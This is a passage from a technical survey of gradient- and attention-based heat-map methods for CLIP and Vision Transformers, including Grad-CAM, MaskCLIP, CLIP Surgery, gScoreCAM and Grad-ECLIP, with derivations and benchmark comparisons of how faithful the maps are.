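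The first normalisation is free of context from other patches only in the first block. In the twelfth, $X$ has already been through eleven rounds of attention, so Wall and colleagues' reason for describing the normalisation as context-free, that it comes before attention, does not hold there.

### Patch weights and [CLS] weights

To turn tokens into a grid, a program deletes the [CLS] row and arranges the remaining rows in patch order, left to right and top to bottom. With 14 patches to a row, patch token 30 goes in the third row, second column. Deleting the last row of the matrix instead would also leave 196 tokens, but each patch's value would land one cell too late.

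The entries of a token then serve as channels, and each channel needs a weight. Write $F_{im}$ for entry $m$ of token $i$, with [CLS] as token 0. Wall and colleagues describe two ways to compute the weights:

$$\alpha_m = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\partial y}{\partial F_{im}} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \alpha_m = \frac{\partial y}{\partial F_{0m}}$$

In both cases the map is $L_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(\sum_m \alpha_m F_{im})$. Averaging the gradient over patches, as the original Grad-CAM does, measures how the score responds when a channel rises in all patches together. The [CLS] gradient measures how the score responds when the channel rises in the [CLS] token. A map with [CLS] weights is bright where a patch token points in the direction the [CLS] token would have to move to raise the score. The brightness reflects this similarity in direction, so a patch can be bright without having influenced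 the score.

### Why patches in the last block can have no gradient

Let $z_0$ be the [CLS] token at the output of the last block and $z_1,\dots,z_N$ the patch tokens there. CLIP computes its image vector from $z_0$ alone, as $v = W\,\mathrm{LN}(z_0)$. Changing a patch token at this point changes nothing in the score:

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial z_i} = 0 \quad\text{for } i = 1,\dots,N$$

This is exactly zero for every image and every text. The same is true for the MLP output and the second normalisation of the last block, because the MLP handles each token separately and no information can pass from a patch to [CLS] after attention.

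The tokens that enter the last block do have a gradient. With one attention head, the [CLS] token receives

$$o = \sum_{j=0}^{N} a_j u_j, \qquad a_j = \mathrm{softmax}_j\Big(\frac{q\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\Big)$$

where $q$ is the query of the [CLS] token, and $k_j$ and $u_j$ are the key and value of token $j$. If $g$ is the gradient of the score with respect to $o$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial u_i} = a_i\,g, \qquad \frac{\partial y}{\partial k_i} = \frac{a_i\; g\cdot(u_i - o)}{\sqrt{d_k}}\;q$$

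A patch can therefore raise the score through its value, by adding more of the features that increase the score. It can also raise it through its key, by drawing more attention when its value contributes more to the score than the average $o$ does. Both gradients contain the factor $a_i$, so they are almost zero for a patch that the [CLS] token barely attends to.

For this reason, Chen, Li and colleagues, in *gScoreCAM*, and Zhao and colleagues use the output of the second-last block when they apply Grad-CAM to CLIP. The first normalisation layer of the last block outputs the same tokens, rescaled, and the widely used library pytorch-grad-cam computes its maps from a block's first normalisation layer. Changing the score so that the image vector is the average of the final patch tokens, as in CLIP-ES, also removes the problem, because every patch then has a gradient at the output.

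If the attribution tensor is the values $u_i$, pooled weighting removes each patch's attention weight $a_i$ from the map. The gradients $a_i g$ all point the same way, so their average over patches is $g$ times a constant, and the map is proportional to $g\cdot u_i$. For example, if one patch has $a = 0.5$ and $g\cdot u = 1$, and another has $a = 0.01$ and $g\cdot u = 2$, pooled weighting makes the second patch twice as bright as the first, although the second contributes almost nothing to the [CLS] token. Entrywise weighting gives them 0.5 and 0.02, respectively.

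Wall and colleagues used one photograph of a soft-coated wheaten terrier to show how much these choices matter. Their model was a ViT-B/16 (the base-size Vision Transformer with 16-pixel patches) trained as an ordinary classifier, and they explained its top class, which was correct. Combining 12 blocks, six tensors and two kinds of weight gave 144 maps, and the attention of the [CLS] token without gradients gave another 12. They describe these as "well over 100" plausible maps for one model. Some cover the dog, others its surroundings, and some look almost inverted. Maps from the middle blocks often looked more convincing than those from the last block, where several were nearly blank.

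One photograph is enough to show that "Grad-CAM on a ViT-B/16" does not identify a single map, because the map also depends on which tensor is used. It can't show which tensor is best, and a map that looks convincing is not necessarily faithful to the model. If an author tries several tensors and prints only the tidiest map, readers can't see that choice.

### When Grad-CAM becomes patch-text similarity

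In one simple model, the opposite of the zero-gradient case occurs and every patch has the same gradient. Let the image vector be the mean of linearly projected patch tokens, and let the score be its dot product with the text vector:

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i W x_i, \qquad y = v\cdot t$$

Then $\partial y/\partial x_i = W^\top t/N$ for every patch, and averaging over patches changes nothing. The map is

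$$L_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\frac{1}{N}\,(W x_i)\cdot t\Big)$$

This is the dot product of the text vector with the patch's own projected vector $p_i = W x_i$, up to a constant and the ReLU, so it can be computed without a backward pass. The result is class activation mapping with the text vector in place of the classifier's weights.

With cosine similarity, the gradient is still the same at every patch, but $\hat t - s\hat v$ replaces the text vector. The map becomes proportional to $\mathrm{ReLU}(p_i\cdot\hat t - s\,p_i\cdot\hat v)$, whose values sum to zero over the patches before the ReLU. Computing a separate cosine for each patch gives a third map, because it divides each patch vector by its own length. An example with two patches and the text vector $(1, 0)$ is enough to distinguish the three maps.

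| Patch vector | Grad-CAM on the dot product | Grad-CAM on the cosine | Separate cosine per patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 8) | 6 | −1.3 | 0.6 |
| (3, 0) | 3 | 1.3 | 1.0 |

The Grad-CAM columns omit constant factors. The long vector dominates the dot-product map because it contributes more to the average. Both cosine maps give a higher value to the short vector, which has exactly the same direction as the text vector.

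The effect of a final layer normalisation on this result depends on where it sits. If the model normalises each token and then averages, the reduction still holds for tokens taken after the normalisation. For tokens taken before it, the gradient differs from patch to patch, so pooling becomes an approximation. Entrywise weighting fails for these tokens because making a token longer doesn't change its normalised version. The gradient is therefore at right angles to the token, and their dot product is zero at every patch. If the model averages first and then normalises, all patches share one gradient again, but their values cancel as they do with the cosine.

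### Comparing patches with the text directly

Many programs skip the gradient and compare patch vectors with the text vector. *Sparse Attention for Dense Open-Vocabulary Prediction in CLIP* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which the program takes the patch tokens after the last block, applies the same final normalisation and projection that CLIP applies to [CLS], computes the cosine with the prompt for each class, and enlarges the grid to the image size.

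Training never adjusted CLIP's patch-token outputs to match a text, because the training loss depends on the same scores as the predictions, and those scores have no gradient at the final patch tokens. The outputs do, however, pass through weights trained for the [CLS] token.

Zhou, Loy and Dai (2021), in *Extract Free Dense Labels from CLIP*, found a better set of patch vectors in the values of the last attention layer. Their method is called MaskCLIP. It's easiest to follow in the versions of CLIP built on a ResNet, a kind of convolutional network. These end in an attention layer whose query is the average of the whole grid. Ignoring the split into heads, the image vector is

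$$v = \sum_i a_i\,P u_i$$

with $P$ a linear projection. It is a weighted average of projected values, so each $P u_i$ lies in the space where CLIP compares images with texts. MaskCLIP drops the attention weights and uses the similarity between $P u_i$ and $t$ as the map. For a dot-product score, Grad-CAM with pooled weighting on the values gives the same map up to the ReLU and a constant. Entrywise weighting gives $a_i\,(P u_i\cdot t)$, which is the amount each position contributes to the score.

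Zhou and colleagues tested the maps by assigning each pixel to the class with the highest similarity and measuring the mean overlap with hand-drawn regions. On PASCAL Context, a set of photographs with 59 labelled classes, the unmodified final patch features of a ViT-B/16 reached an overlap of 9.0%. Using the value vectors instead raised this to 21.7%, and two refinements that need no training raised it to 25.5%. With a ResNet-50, the value vectors raised the overlap from 8.3% to 18.5%.

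The unmodified similarity maps have low overlap, and they also tend to highlight the background and leave the object dark, according to *Exploring Visual Interpretability for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training* (2022), which attributes this second fault to the pooling step. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Explainability of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training*, measured the effect as a contrast, which is the map's average value on the object minus its average value elsewhere, on a scale from −100 to 100. The figures below are for PASCAL VOC 2012. RCLIP is the reversed similarity map from the 2022 paper, and CLIP Surgery is the method Li, Wang and colleagues propose.

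| Map | Overlap, ResNet-50 | Contrast, ResNet-50 | Overlap, ViT-B/16 | Contrast, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch-text similarity | 17.8 | −27.9 | 17.4 | −19.9 |
| RCLIP | 41.2 | 27.9 | 37.4 | 18.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.9 | 1.8 | 17.9 | −14.5 |
| CLIP Surgery | 53.9 | 44.6 | 55.8 | 41.6 |

Inverting the map more than doubled its overlap with the object. Grad-CAM on the ViT-B/16 has most of the same fault. This fits the derivation above, since pooled weights on late tokens approximate a patch-text similarity, so the map is no better than the tokens.

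CLIP Surgery changes how the patch vectors are calculated. In ordinary attention, a patch attends to patches whose keys match its query, but Li, Wang and colleagues found that these often belong to a different object or to the background. They replace $\mathrm{softmax}(QK^\top)V$ with $\mathrm{softmax}(VV^\top)V$, with a scale factor inside the softmax, so that each patch attends mostly to itself and to similar patches. Alongside the unchanged original path, a second path through the later blocks adds up these new attention outputs and omits the MLPs. It omits them because the last MLP's output had a cosine of only 0.12 with the correct labels, well below the cosine between CLIP's final vector and incorrect labels. CLIP Surgery also subtracts what the maps for different classes have in common, because even an empty text produced much the same spots.

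Most of the gain comes from changing the attention. On PASCAL Context, changing the last attention layer alone raised the contrast from −16.7 to 29.1. All the architecture changes together raised it to 31.2, and then subtracting the common part raised it to 34.3.

Li, Wang and colleagues present the result as an explanation of the original CLIP, because every weight in it comes from CLIP. Zhao and colleagues object that a map computed only in the forward direction can highlight features that played no part in the prediction. The objection is strong for CLIP Surgery, because its second path doesn't feed into CLIP's image vector. Its maps show where features computed with CLIP's weights match the text. They are well suited to outlining the dog on the bed, but they can't show whether the dog's patches raised the photograph's similarity to "a dog".

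### gScoreCAM and the ResNet versions of CLIP

The ResNet versions of CLIP have the last convolutional layer that Grad-CAM was designed for. Attention pooling uses every position in that layer's grid, so the gradient doesn't vanish. But Grad-CAM works poorly on these models, and Chen and colleagues suspected that the channels were the cause. A channel in CLIP tends to respond to many unrelated things, including written words. The model they studied, RN50x16, has 3,072 channels on a 12 × 12 grid.

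An older method, ScoreCAM, weights channels without using gradients. It enlarges each channel to the size of the image, multiplies the image by it so that only the regions where the channel is active stay visible, and runs the model on the result. A softmax over the scores for all the masked images gives the channel weights. This takes more than 3,000 runs per heat map. gScoreCAM uses gradients only to select channels. It ranks them by their average gradient, which Grad-CAM uses as the channel weight, and applies ScoreCAM to the top 300.

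Chen and colleagues drew a box around the largest bright region of each map and compared it with the true box. On COCO and PartImageNet, a box counts as correct if the overlap is at least half. COCO photographs usually contain several objects, and the targets in PartImageNet are parts such as a bird's wing. For ImageNet-v2, whose images mostly have one central object, the measure averages over three overlap thresholds.

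| Method | CLIP version | ImageNet-v2 | COCO | PartImageNet | Seconds per map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | RN50x16 | 38.9 | 11.6 | 10.9 | 0.2 |
| ScoreCAM | RN50x16 | 57.8 | 20.4 | 15.8 | 55.8 |
| gScoreCAM | RN50x16 | 56.6 | 20.8 | 16.3 | 7.4 |
| gScoreCAM | ViT-B/32 | 45.3 | 12.7 | 10.7 | 0.8 |

Grad-CAM scored 38.9 on ImageNet-v2, worse than a fixed blob in the middle of every picture, which scored 52.5. About 47% of its channel weights were negative, and the average map was negative everywhere before the ReLU.

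Ranking channels by gradient explains little of the improvement. When Chen and colleagues picked 300 channels at random, the method still scored 55.1 on ImageNet-v2 and 18.6 on COCO. Most of the gain over Grad-CAM therefore comes from replacing gradients with measured scores, which suggests that a channel's gradient poorly predicts the score when the channel's whole region is kept and the rest of the image is blacked out.

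gScoreCAM's advantage over Grad-CAM does not extend to Vision Transformers. In tests by Li, Wang and colleagues on PASCAL VOC, gScoreCAM reached an overlap of 48.5 when applied to a ResNet-50, about twice that of Grad-CAM, but only 11.3 when applied to a ViT-B/16, below Grad-CAM's 17.9. Chen and colleagues say that their own method generalises poorly to transformers.

### What a late patch token contains

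Every method that reshapes tokens into a grid relies on each token describing the patch at its own position. Attention weakens that link in each block by adding content from other tokens. After eleven blocks, a bedsheet token in the photograph of the dog may contain a good deal of information about the dog. If its features then raise the similarity to "a dog", Grad-CAM will colour the bedsheet. The map would correctly show that this token raised the score, but it would mislead the reader about which part of the picture the information came from.

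Some tokens seem to lose most of the information about their own patch. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found that a few patch tokens have vectors roughly ten times as long as the others. These tokens made up 2.4% of all tokens in the largest version of DINOv2, an image encoder trained without text. They appeared around the middle blocks, mostly in uniform background areas where a patch looks like its neighbours. Darcet and colleagues trained linear models to find out what information these tokens contain.

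| Linear model's task, from a single token | Ordinary patch token | High-norm token |
|---|---|---|
| Find the token's position (% correct) | 41.7 | 22.8 |
| Reconstruct the patch's pixels (error) | 18.4 | 25.2 |
| Name the aircraft model in the picture (% correct) | 17.1 | 79.1 |
| Name the car model in the picture (% correct) | 10.8 | 85.2 |

"Vision Transformers Need Registers" concludes that the encoder discards the content of redundant patches and uses their tokens to store information about the whole image. These outlier tokens also appear in OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP.

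Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, traced these long vectors in OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16 to fewer than ten neurons, which fire just before the outliers appear in the MLP of layer 6. They could make the vectors appear anywhere in the image, even in the shape of a heart, by copying the activations of such neurons to other positions. They could also move the vectors out of the image into an extra token, and ImageNet accuracy stayed at 71.3%. Switching the neurons off lowered accuracy by about 20%. So the model needs the content of these tokens, but they don't have to be on any particular background patch.

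Grad-CAM multiplies activations by weights, so a token vector ten times as long as the others can easily become the brightest cell in the heat map, and rescaling for display then dims every other cell. The first normalisation of block 12 reduces this effect by giving all the tokens from block 11's residual output a similar length. Two maps that differ only in whether they use the tokens before or after this normalisation can have visibly different background spots.

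What the long vectors store is less certain. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) splits the activations of DINOv2 into features and uses a vision-language model to describe the patches where each feature is strongest. The descriptions for high-norm tokens are mostly about background and texture. The method may be biased towards that answer, because these tokens sit on background patches whatever they contain, but a check in CLIP's feature space agreed. Papers also define high-norm tokens differently. Darcet and colleagues count tokens above a fixed length, while *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) takes the longest 2% in each model, so it necessarily finds outliers in every model.

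As a remedy, Darcet and colleagues propose training the encoder with registers, extra tokens that belong to no patch and can store such information. This removes the background spots from the attention maps. But *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (2025) points out that the [CLS] token can then take information from the registers as well as from patches. A program that reshapes patch tokens into a grid discards the registers along with [CLS], so the cleaner map may be missing part of the evidence for the score.

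### Two uses on CLIP

In segmentation, a misplaced bright spot does limited harm if a later step can catch it. *CLIP as RNN* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes such a system. The user supplies a list of texts, some of which may name things that aren't in the picture. The system computes a CLIP-ES heat map for each text, with some background texts added to the list. It turns the map into a mask, marks the masked region on the image, for example with a red circle, and uses a second CLIP model to score how well the marked region fits the text. It then drops the texts with low scores and repeats the process with the rest until the list stops changing. Two rounds are enough for most images.

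On PASCAL VOC, the mean overlap was 67.6 with maps made by the CLIP-ES method and 41.1 with plain Grad-CAM, whose settings Sun and colleagues had not tuned. With CLIP-ES maps and only one round of filtering, it was 15.2, so repeating the filtering made more difference than the type of map. A larger encoder, ViT-L/14, gave worse maps than ViT-B/16 (57.6 against 67.6), although its grid is finer.

The map matters more when researchers use it to diagnose the model. In *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?*, Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni (2025) studied why CLIP confuses which property belongs to which object. They gave a ViT-L/14 a picture of a red square and a green circle. The map for "a green circle" highlighted the circle, but the map for "a green square", which was not in the picture, was split between the two shapes. They interpreted this as a failure to bind colour to shape. In a photograph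 of a dog behind a flower pot, the map for "a dog" highlighted the snout, face and paws, while the map for "a dog behind a pot" was scattered over the dog, pot and background.

CLIP may well have this weakness, but the maps are weak evidence for it. As with the dog and the prompt "sheep", each shape shares something with the text, so both could raise the similarity even in a model that would score a picture of a real green square far higher. Comparing CLIP's scores for the two pictures would test this directly. The scattered map could also come from token mixing and background storage, which Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues themselves mention to explain why single neurons in late layers respond in the wrong places. Both would also put heat in the wrong places in a Grad-CAM map from those layers.

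Their description also doesn't fully specify how the map is computed. It gives the target as the probability of a prompt in one place and as its similarity in another. It places the attribution tensor at the "final MLP layer", with gradients averaged over the image positions. If that is the MLP of the last block and the score comes from [CLS], those gradients are all zero and the maps should be blank. The published maps are not blank, so the calculation must have differed from the description, perhaps by including the [CLS] token in the average. In that case, the maps show which final patch tokens resemble the direction that would raise the score, although those tokens had no influence on the score.

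## Reading the map from self-attention in the image encoder

CLIP's score does not use the patch tokens output by the last block, but it depends on the attention weights that determine how much the [CLS] token takes from each patch. A map of the raw attention weights does not show whether a patch raised or lowered the similarity to the caption, so several methods combine the weights with their gradients.

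### The caption affects only the gradient

In a dual encoder, the image encoder receives no text. Its attention weights for the photograph of the dog on the bed are therefore the same whether the caption is "a dog", "a bed" or "a teapot". The gradient of the similarity with respect to those weights does change with the caption. As before, let $a_i$ be the weight that the [CLS] token gives to patch $i$ in the last block, $u_i$ the patch's value vector, $o=\sum_j a_j u_j$ the result, and $g$ the gradient of the score $y$ with respect to $o$. Raising $a_i$ slightly adds a little of $u_i$ to $o$, so

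$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_i} = g\cdot u_i$$

The value $u_i$ depends only on the image, while $g$ also depends on the text vector, which is backpropagated through the projection and the last MLP. With several heads, the same relation holds for each head $h$, using that head's parts of $g$ and $u_i$: $\partial y/\partial a_i^h = g^h\cdot u_i^h$.

This gradient measures the effect of raising one weight while the others stay fixed, but under the softmax a patch gains attention only if other patches lose it. As with the keys earlier, more attention to a patch raises the score only if $g\cdot u_i$ exceeds $g\cdot o$. If $g\cdot u_i$ is 1 and $g\cdot o$ is 2, the gradient with respect to the weight is positive, so the patch counts as evidence for the caption, even though more attention to it would lower the score. The methods below all differentiate after the softmax, so they don't account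 for the attention that other patches lose.

### Grad-CAM with heads as channels

In Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, Grad-CAM serves as a baseline for a Vision Transformer trained as an ordinary classifier. The best version they found uses the [CLS] row of the last attention layer, without the entry for [CLS] itself. Each head plays the part of a channel. With $H$ heads and $N$ patches, pooled weighting gives

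$$\alpha_h = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_i^h}, \qquad L_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{h=1}^{H}\alpha_h\,a_i^h\Big)$$

Wall and colleagues also describe a variant that applies the ReLU to each head before summing the heads, so a head with a negative weight drops out instead of cancelling the others.

The text can affect this map only through the $H$ numbers $\alpha_h$. The attention rows stay fixed, and the map is always a mixture of them. Two captions can therefore produce the same map even if their gradients favour different patches, as in this example with two heads and three patches.

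| Patch | Attention, head 1 | Attention, head 2 | Gradients for "a dog" | Gradients for "a bed" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.8 and 0.5 | −0.1 and −0.4 |
| Bed | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.2 and −0.3 | 0.6 and 0.4 |
| Wall | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.0 and −0.5 | 0.1 and −0.3 |

For both captions, the gradients average 0.2 in the first head and −0.1 in the second, so both get the same map, with 0.09 for the dog, 0.04 for the bed and 0 for the wall. Entrywise weighting gives them different maps. It multiplies each attention weight by its own gradient, sets negative results to zero and averages over the heads. With this method, "a dog" gives 0.225 for the dog and 0 elsewhere, while "a bed" gives 0.13 for the bed, 0.005 for the wall and 0 for the dog.

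### Gradient-weighted attention through all the layers

The last block's attention also leaves out the mixing of tokens in earlier blocks, so its [CLS] row attributes to the bedsheet any content that the bedsheet tokens took from the dog in those blocks. An older method called attention rollout includes this mixing. It averages the heads in each layer, adds the identity matrix $I$ to represent the part of each token that the residual path passes on unchanged, and multiplies the resulting matrices from the last layer to the first. But rollout uses no gradient, so its map is the same for every class or caption.

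Chefer and colleagues still multiplied the attention matrices across layers, but weighted them first. Their first method computes a relevance value for every attention entry. It starts with a relevance of 1 for the chosen class and works backwards, dividing each layer's relevance among the inputs in proportion to their contributions, so the total stays the same. Residual connections make this unstable, because two branches may contribute 1,001 and −1,000 to a sum of 1. The method therefore rescales the shares at each residual connection. It then multiplies each attention entry's relevance by the entry's gradient, keeps the positive products and averages them over the heads.

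In a second paper from the same year, Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, replaced the relevance values with the attention weights themselves. This general method is much easier to program, since it needs only the attention maps and their gradients. For each layer $l$, it computes

$$\bar A^{(l)} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\Big(\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^{(h,l)}}\odot A^{(h,l)}\Big)^{+}$$

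where $A^{(h,l)}$ is the full attention map of one head, $\odot$ multiplies matching entries, and the plus sign sets negative results to zero. A table $R$ starts as the identity matrix, because before any attention each token contains only itself. Going from the first layer to the last, the program updates it by

$$R \leftarrow R + \bar A^{(l)}R$$

and at the end it reads off the [CLS] row for the patches. For two layers the result is

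$$R = I + \bar A^{(1)} + \bar A^{(2)} + \bar A^{(2)}\bar A^{(1)}$$

The two single terms credit a patch when the [CLS] token attended to it directly, and the product credits a patch whose content arrived through another token. The bedsheet keeps its own credit even when some of it also goes to the dog. The gradient in $\bar A^{(1)}$ already includes everything that later layers do with the content, so the product is not an application of the chain rule.

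In practice the indirect paths may contribute little. Chefer and colleagues note that the gradients usually make the entries of $\bar A$ small, and an indirect path multiplies these entries together, which makes its contribution much smaller still. The relative brightness of patches in the general method therefore depends on the scale of the target score, unlike in Grad-CAM. Suppose the target score is the cosine similarity, and in the last block the [CLS] row of $\bar A$ has 0.02 for the bedsheet and 0.01 for the dog. In the block before, the bedsheet's row has 0.01 for the dog. With all other entries at zero, the bedsheet ends with 0.02 and the dog with $0.01 + 0.02\times0.01 = 0.0102$. If the user instead differentiates CLIP's logit at a temperature of 0.01, every entry becomes 100 times larger, so the bedsheet ends with 2 and the dog with $1 + 2\times1 = 3$. The brightest patch changes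 from the bedsheet to the dog, even though the two scores rank all captions identically.

Chefer and colleagues tested the methods on 50,000 ImageNet photographs by masking pixels in order of heat and recording the classifier's accuracy. With a good map, accuracy should fall quickly when the brightest pixels are masked first and slowly when the darkest are masked first. The first two columns give the average accuracy, in per cent, with between 10% and 90% of the pixels masked, using maps for the predicted class. The last column gives the maps' overlap with outlined objects in a separate set of 4,276 pictures.

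| Map | Brightest first (lower is better) | Darkest first (higher is better) | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, last layer | 23.99 | 45.55 | 46.37 |
| Rollout | 20.05 | 53.10 | 55.42 |
| Grad-CAM, last layer's [CLS] row | 34.06 | 41.52 | 40.82 |
| Relevance times gradient, all layers | 17.03 | 54.16 | 61.95 |
| Attention times gradient, all layers | 17.32 | 54.61 | not given |

Grad-CAM did worse than the raw attention it started from. Still, among the older methods, only its maps clearly changed between two animals in the same picture, though Chefer and colleagues did not find those maps convincing. The poor results therefore apply to one way of using the gradient, in which it is reduced to one number per attention head.

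Most of the improvement comes from the last layer. When Chefer and colleagues used relevance times gradient in the last block alone, accuracy averaged 18.01 with the brightest pixels masked first and the overlap was 59.93, close to the results for all layers. Using only a block near the input did worse, at 27.33 and 39.06. The results may not carry over to larger models. Mehri (2024), in *SkipPLUS*, reports that a method labelled GenAtt (apparently the general method) did worse than Grad-CAM on EVA Large, a bigger Vision Transformer, and proposes leaving out the first few layers. The code library Towhee, which applies the general method to CLIP's image encoder, lets the user choose the layer at which the multiplication starts, which also changes the map.

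### Grad-ECLIP step by step

Attention-based maps have a further problem in CLIP, where Zhao and colleagues found that the softmax puts almost all of its weight on a few patches. Any map multiplied by those weights is nearly blank elsewhere. Their alternative, Grad-ECLIP, first published in *Gradient-based Visual Explanation for Transformer-based CLIP* (2024), uses the value vectors as its feature map and replaces the softmax weights with less concentrated ones.

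The derivation starts by treating CLIP's image vector as a sum of contributions from each layer's attention. This leaves out the MLPs and assumes that the final normalisation and projection are linear. For the last layer, Zhao and colleagues then look for the weighted sum of the channels of $o$ that best matches the slope of the score. The best weights are simply the gradient $g$, which gives

$$y \approx g\cdot o = \sum_i a_i\,(g\cdot u_i)$$

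Each term of the sum belongs to one patch, so the terms could already serve as a heat map. To compute the actual map, a program does the following:

1. It runs CLIP on the image and text, with the last attention layer of the image encoder changed from 12 heads to a single head.
2. It differentiates the cosine similarity with respect to the [CLS] token's attention output $o$, which gives one weight $g_c$ per channel.
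3. It multiplies each patch's value vector by these weights and adds up the channels, which gives $g\cdot u_i$.
4. It replaces the softmax weight $a_i$ with a loosened weight $\lambda_i$, computed from the match between the [CLS] query and the patch's key. The worst match among the patches becomes 0, the best becomes 1, and the others fall in between.
5. It multiplies the two and sets negative results to zero:

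$$H_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda_i\; g\cdot u_i)$$

Grad-ECLIP does not pool the gradient over patches, because $o$ is a single vector. It is therefore related to Grad-CAM with [CLS] weights. It differs from the version that uses final patch tokens in that the [CLS] token receives the values $u_i$, so $g$ applies to them directly.

Grad-ECLIP highlighted a person's hands for the text "holding", and for "standing" it highlighted the legs and some sticks standing in the snow behind. Zhao and colleagues use only the last layer's map for images, but they add up the maps of the last eight layers when they apply the method to CLIP's text encoder to mark important words. Adding layers made the image maps less faithful in their tests on captions from COCO. The gap between the insertion and deletion scores for image retrieval, which should be large, fell from 0.033 with one layer to 0.027 with two and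 −0.044 with four. Chefer and colleagues saw a small gain from extra layers on their classifier, but they multiplied the layers' tables, whereas Zhao and colleagues added finished maps.

### Grad-ECLIP's own results

Zhao and colleagues' main test also used the 50,000 ImageNet photographs. For deletion, they removed 0.5% of the pixels at a time, starting with the brightest on the heat map, for 100 steps, and averaged CLIP's accuracy at picking the right class name. For insertion, they added pixels in the same order. For localisation, they used 12,419 photographs with outlined objects. In the table, "hit rate" is the share of maps whose brightest point lies on the object, and "heat on object" is the share of a map's total heat that lies on the object. All the figures are for a ViT-B/16, and the methods that use text were given the correct class name.

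| Map | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Hit rate | Heat on object | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.383 | 0.249 | 0.122 | 0.132 | 0.001 |
| Grad-CAM, patch tokens | 0.342 | 0.268 | 0.185 | 0.315 | 0.125 |
| General method | 0.336 | 0.361 | 0.471 | 0.444 | 0.089 |
| MaskCLIP | 0.285 | 0.334 | 0.404 | 0.141 | 0.248 |
| CLIP Surgery | 0.312 | 0.383 | 0.576 | 0.398 | 0.347 |
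| Grad-ECLIP with $\lambda_i = 1$ | 0.254 | 0.372 | 0.836 | 0.441 | 0.331 |
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.246 | 0.384 | 0.890 | 0.600 | 0.287 |

Grad-ECLIP has the lowest deletion score and by far the highest hit rate. It is level with CLIP Surgery on insertion, though CLIP Surgery's maps cover more of the object. The Grad-CAM in this table uses patch tokens, so its result does not apply to the version that treats attention heads as channels.

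Grad-ECLIP keeps most of its lead when $\lambda_i$ is set to 1 everywhere, which reduces the map to $g\cdot u_i$. This would be the MaskCLIP map if everything after the attention layer were linear and the score were a dot product. In practice, $g$ also depends on how the MLP, the normalisation and the cosine behave for the particular image. The gap between MaskCLIP and Grad-ECLIP without $\lambda_i$ suggests that these components matter, although the single-head change may account for part of the gap.

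Zhao and colleagues also asked 34 people to guess which of two captions CLIP would score higher. Participants were right 67.6% of the time without heat maps and 80.0% of the time with them. Everyone did the round without maps first, so practice may explain some of the gain. The reported p-value of 0.032 is one-sided, and the two-sided value would be about 0.066.

### The same map from features and from attention

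Cui and Fan (2026) argue in *Debunking Grad-ECLIP* that Grad-ECLIP is less new than it looks and that its maps do not explain CLIP. They disclose that they have a stake in the matter, since they develop attention-based methods themselves and reviewers kept asking them for comparisons with Grad-ECLIP.

Their first argument is the identity from the start of this section. In matrix form, an attention layer computes $O = AV$, where row $i$ of $V$ is the value $u_i$. A small change in the attention changes the output by $dO = dA\,V$, and the score changes by

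$$dy = \mathrm{tr}\Big(\Big(\frac{\partial y}{\partial O}\Big)^{\top} dA\,V\Big) = \mathrm{tr}\Big(V\Big(\frac{\partial y}{\partial O}\Big)^{\top} dA\Big)$$

because the trace $\mathrm{tr}$, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, does not change when the factors rotate. Comparing this with $dy = \mathrm{tr}\big((\partial y/\partial A)^{\top}dA\big)$ gives

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial A} = \frac{\partial y}{\partial O}\,V^{\top}$$

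Row [CLS], column $i$ of this equation is $\partial y/\partial a_i = g\cdot u_i$. The left side is the gradient of an attention weight, and the right side is what Grad-ECLIP obtains by weighting value vectors. A program can therefore compute the same numbers from the gradient of the attention, without accessing the value vectors directly. Cui and Fan call this version Attention-ECLIP. When they removed words from captions in order of importance, the average similarity after two removals was 25.686 with one method and 25.687 with the other.

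The identity makes it possible to write the competing maps for the last block in the same symbols.

| Method | Value for patch $i$ |
|---|---|
| Raw attention | $\frac{1}{H}\sum_h a_i^h$ |
| Grad-CAM, heads as channels | $\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\sum_h \alpha_h a_i^h\big)$, with $\alpha_h$ the average of $g^h\cdot u_j^h$ over patches $j$ |
| General method | $\frac{1}{H}\sum_h \mathrm{ReLU}\big(a_i^h\; g^h\cdot u_i^h\big)$ |
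| Grad-ECLIP | $\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\lambda_i\; g\cdot u_i\big)$, with a single head |

Whether the ReLU is applied before or after the heads are summed can decide if a patch shows up in the heat map. Suppose a patch contributes 0.2 to the score through one head and −0.1 through each of the other eleven. The general method applies the ReLU first, which removes the eleven negative contributions, so the patch is coloured. Summing the heads first gives −0.9, which the ReLU sets to zero, so the patch stays dark.

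Cui and Fan conclude that methods based on intermediate features are only a variant of methods based on attention. The proof covers Grad-ECLIP's first stage but doesn't extend to every feature, because it relies on the values reaching the [CLS] token only through multiplication by the attention weights. A map from the residual output of an earlier block has no such attention-based counterpart, since a token there also influences later queries, keys and values.

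### What changes with a single head

Cui and Fan's more serious objection is to the first step of the procedure. Zhao and colleagues confirm in their paper that the change to a single head applies to the forward pass, so the similarity they differentiate is not the one CLIP computes.

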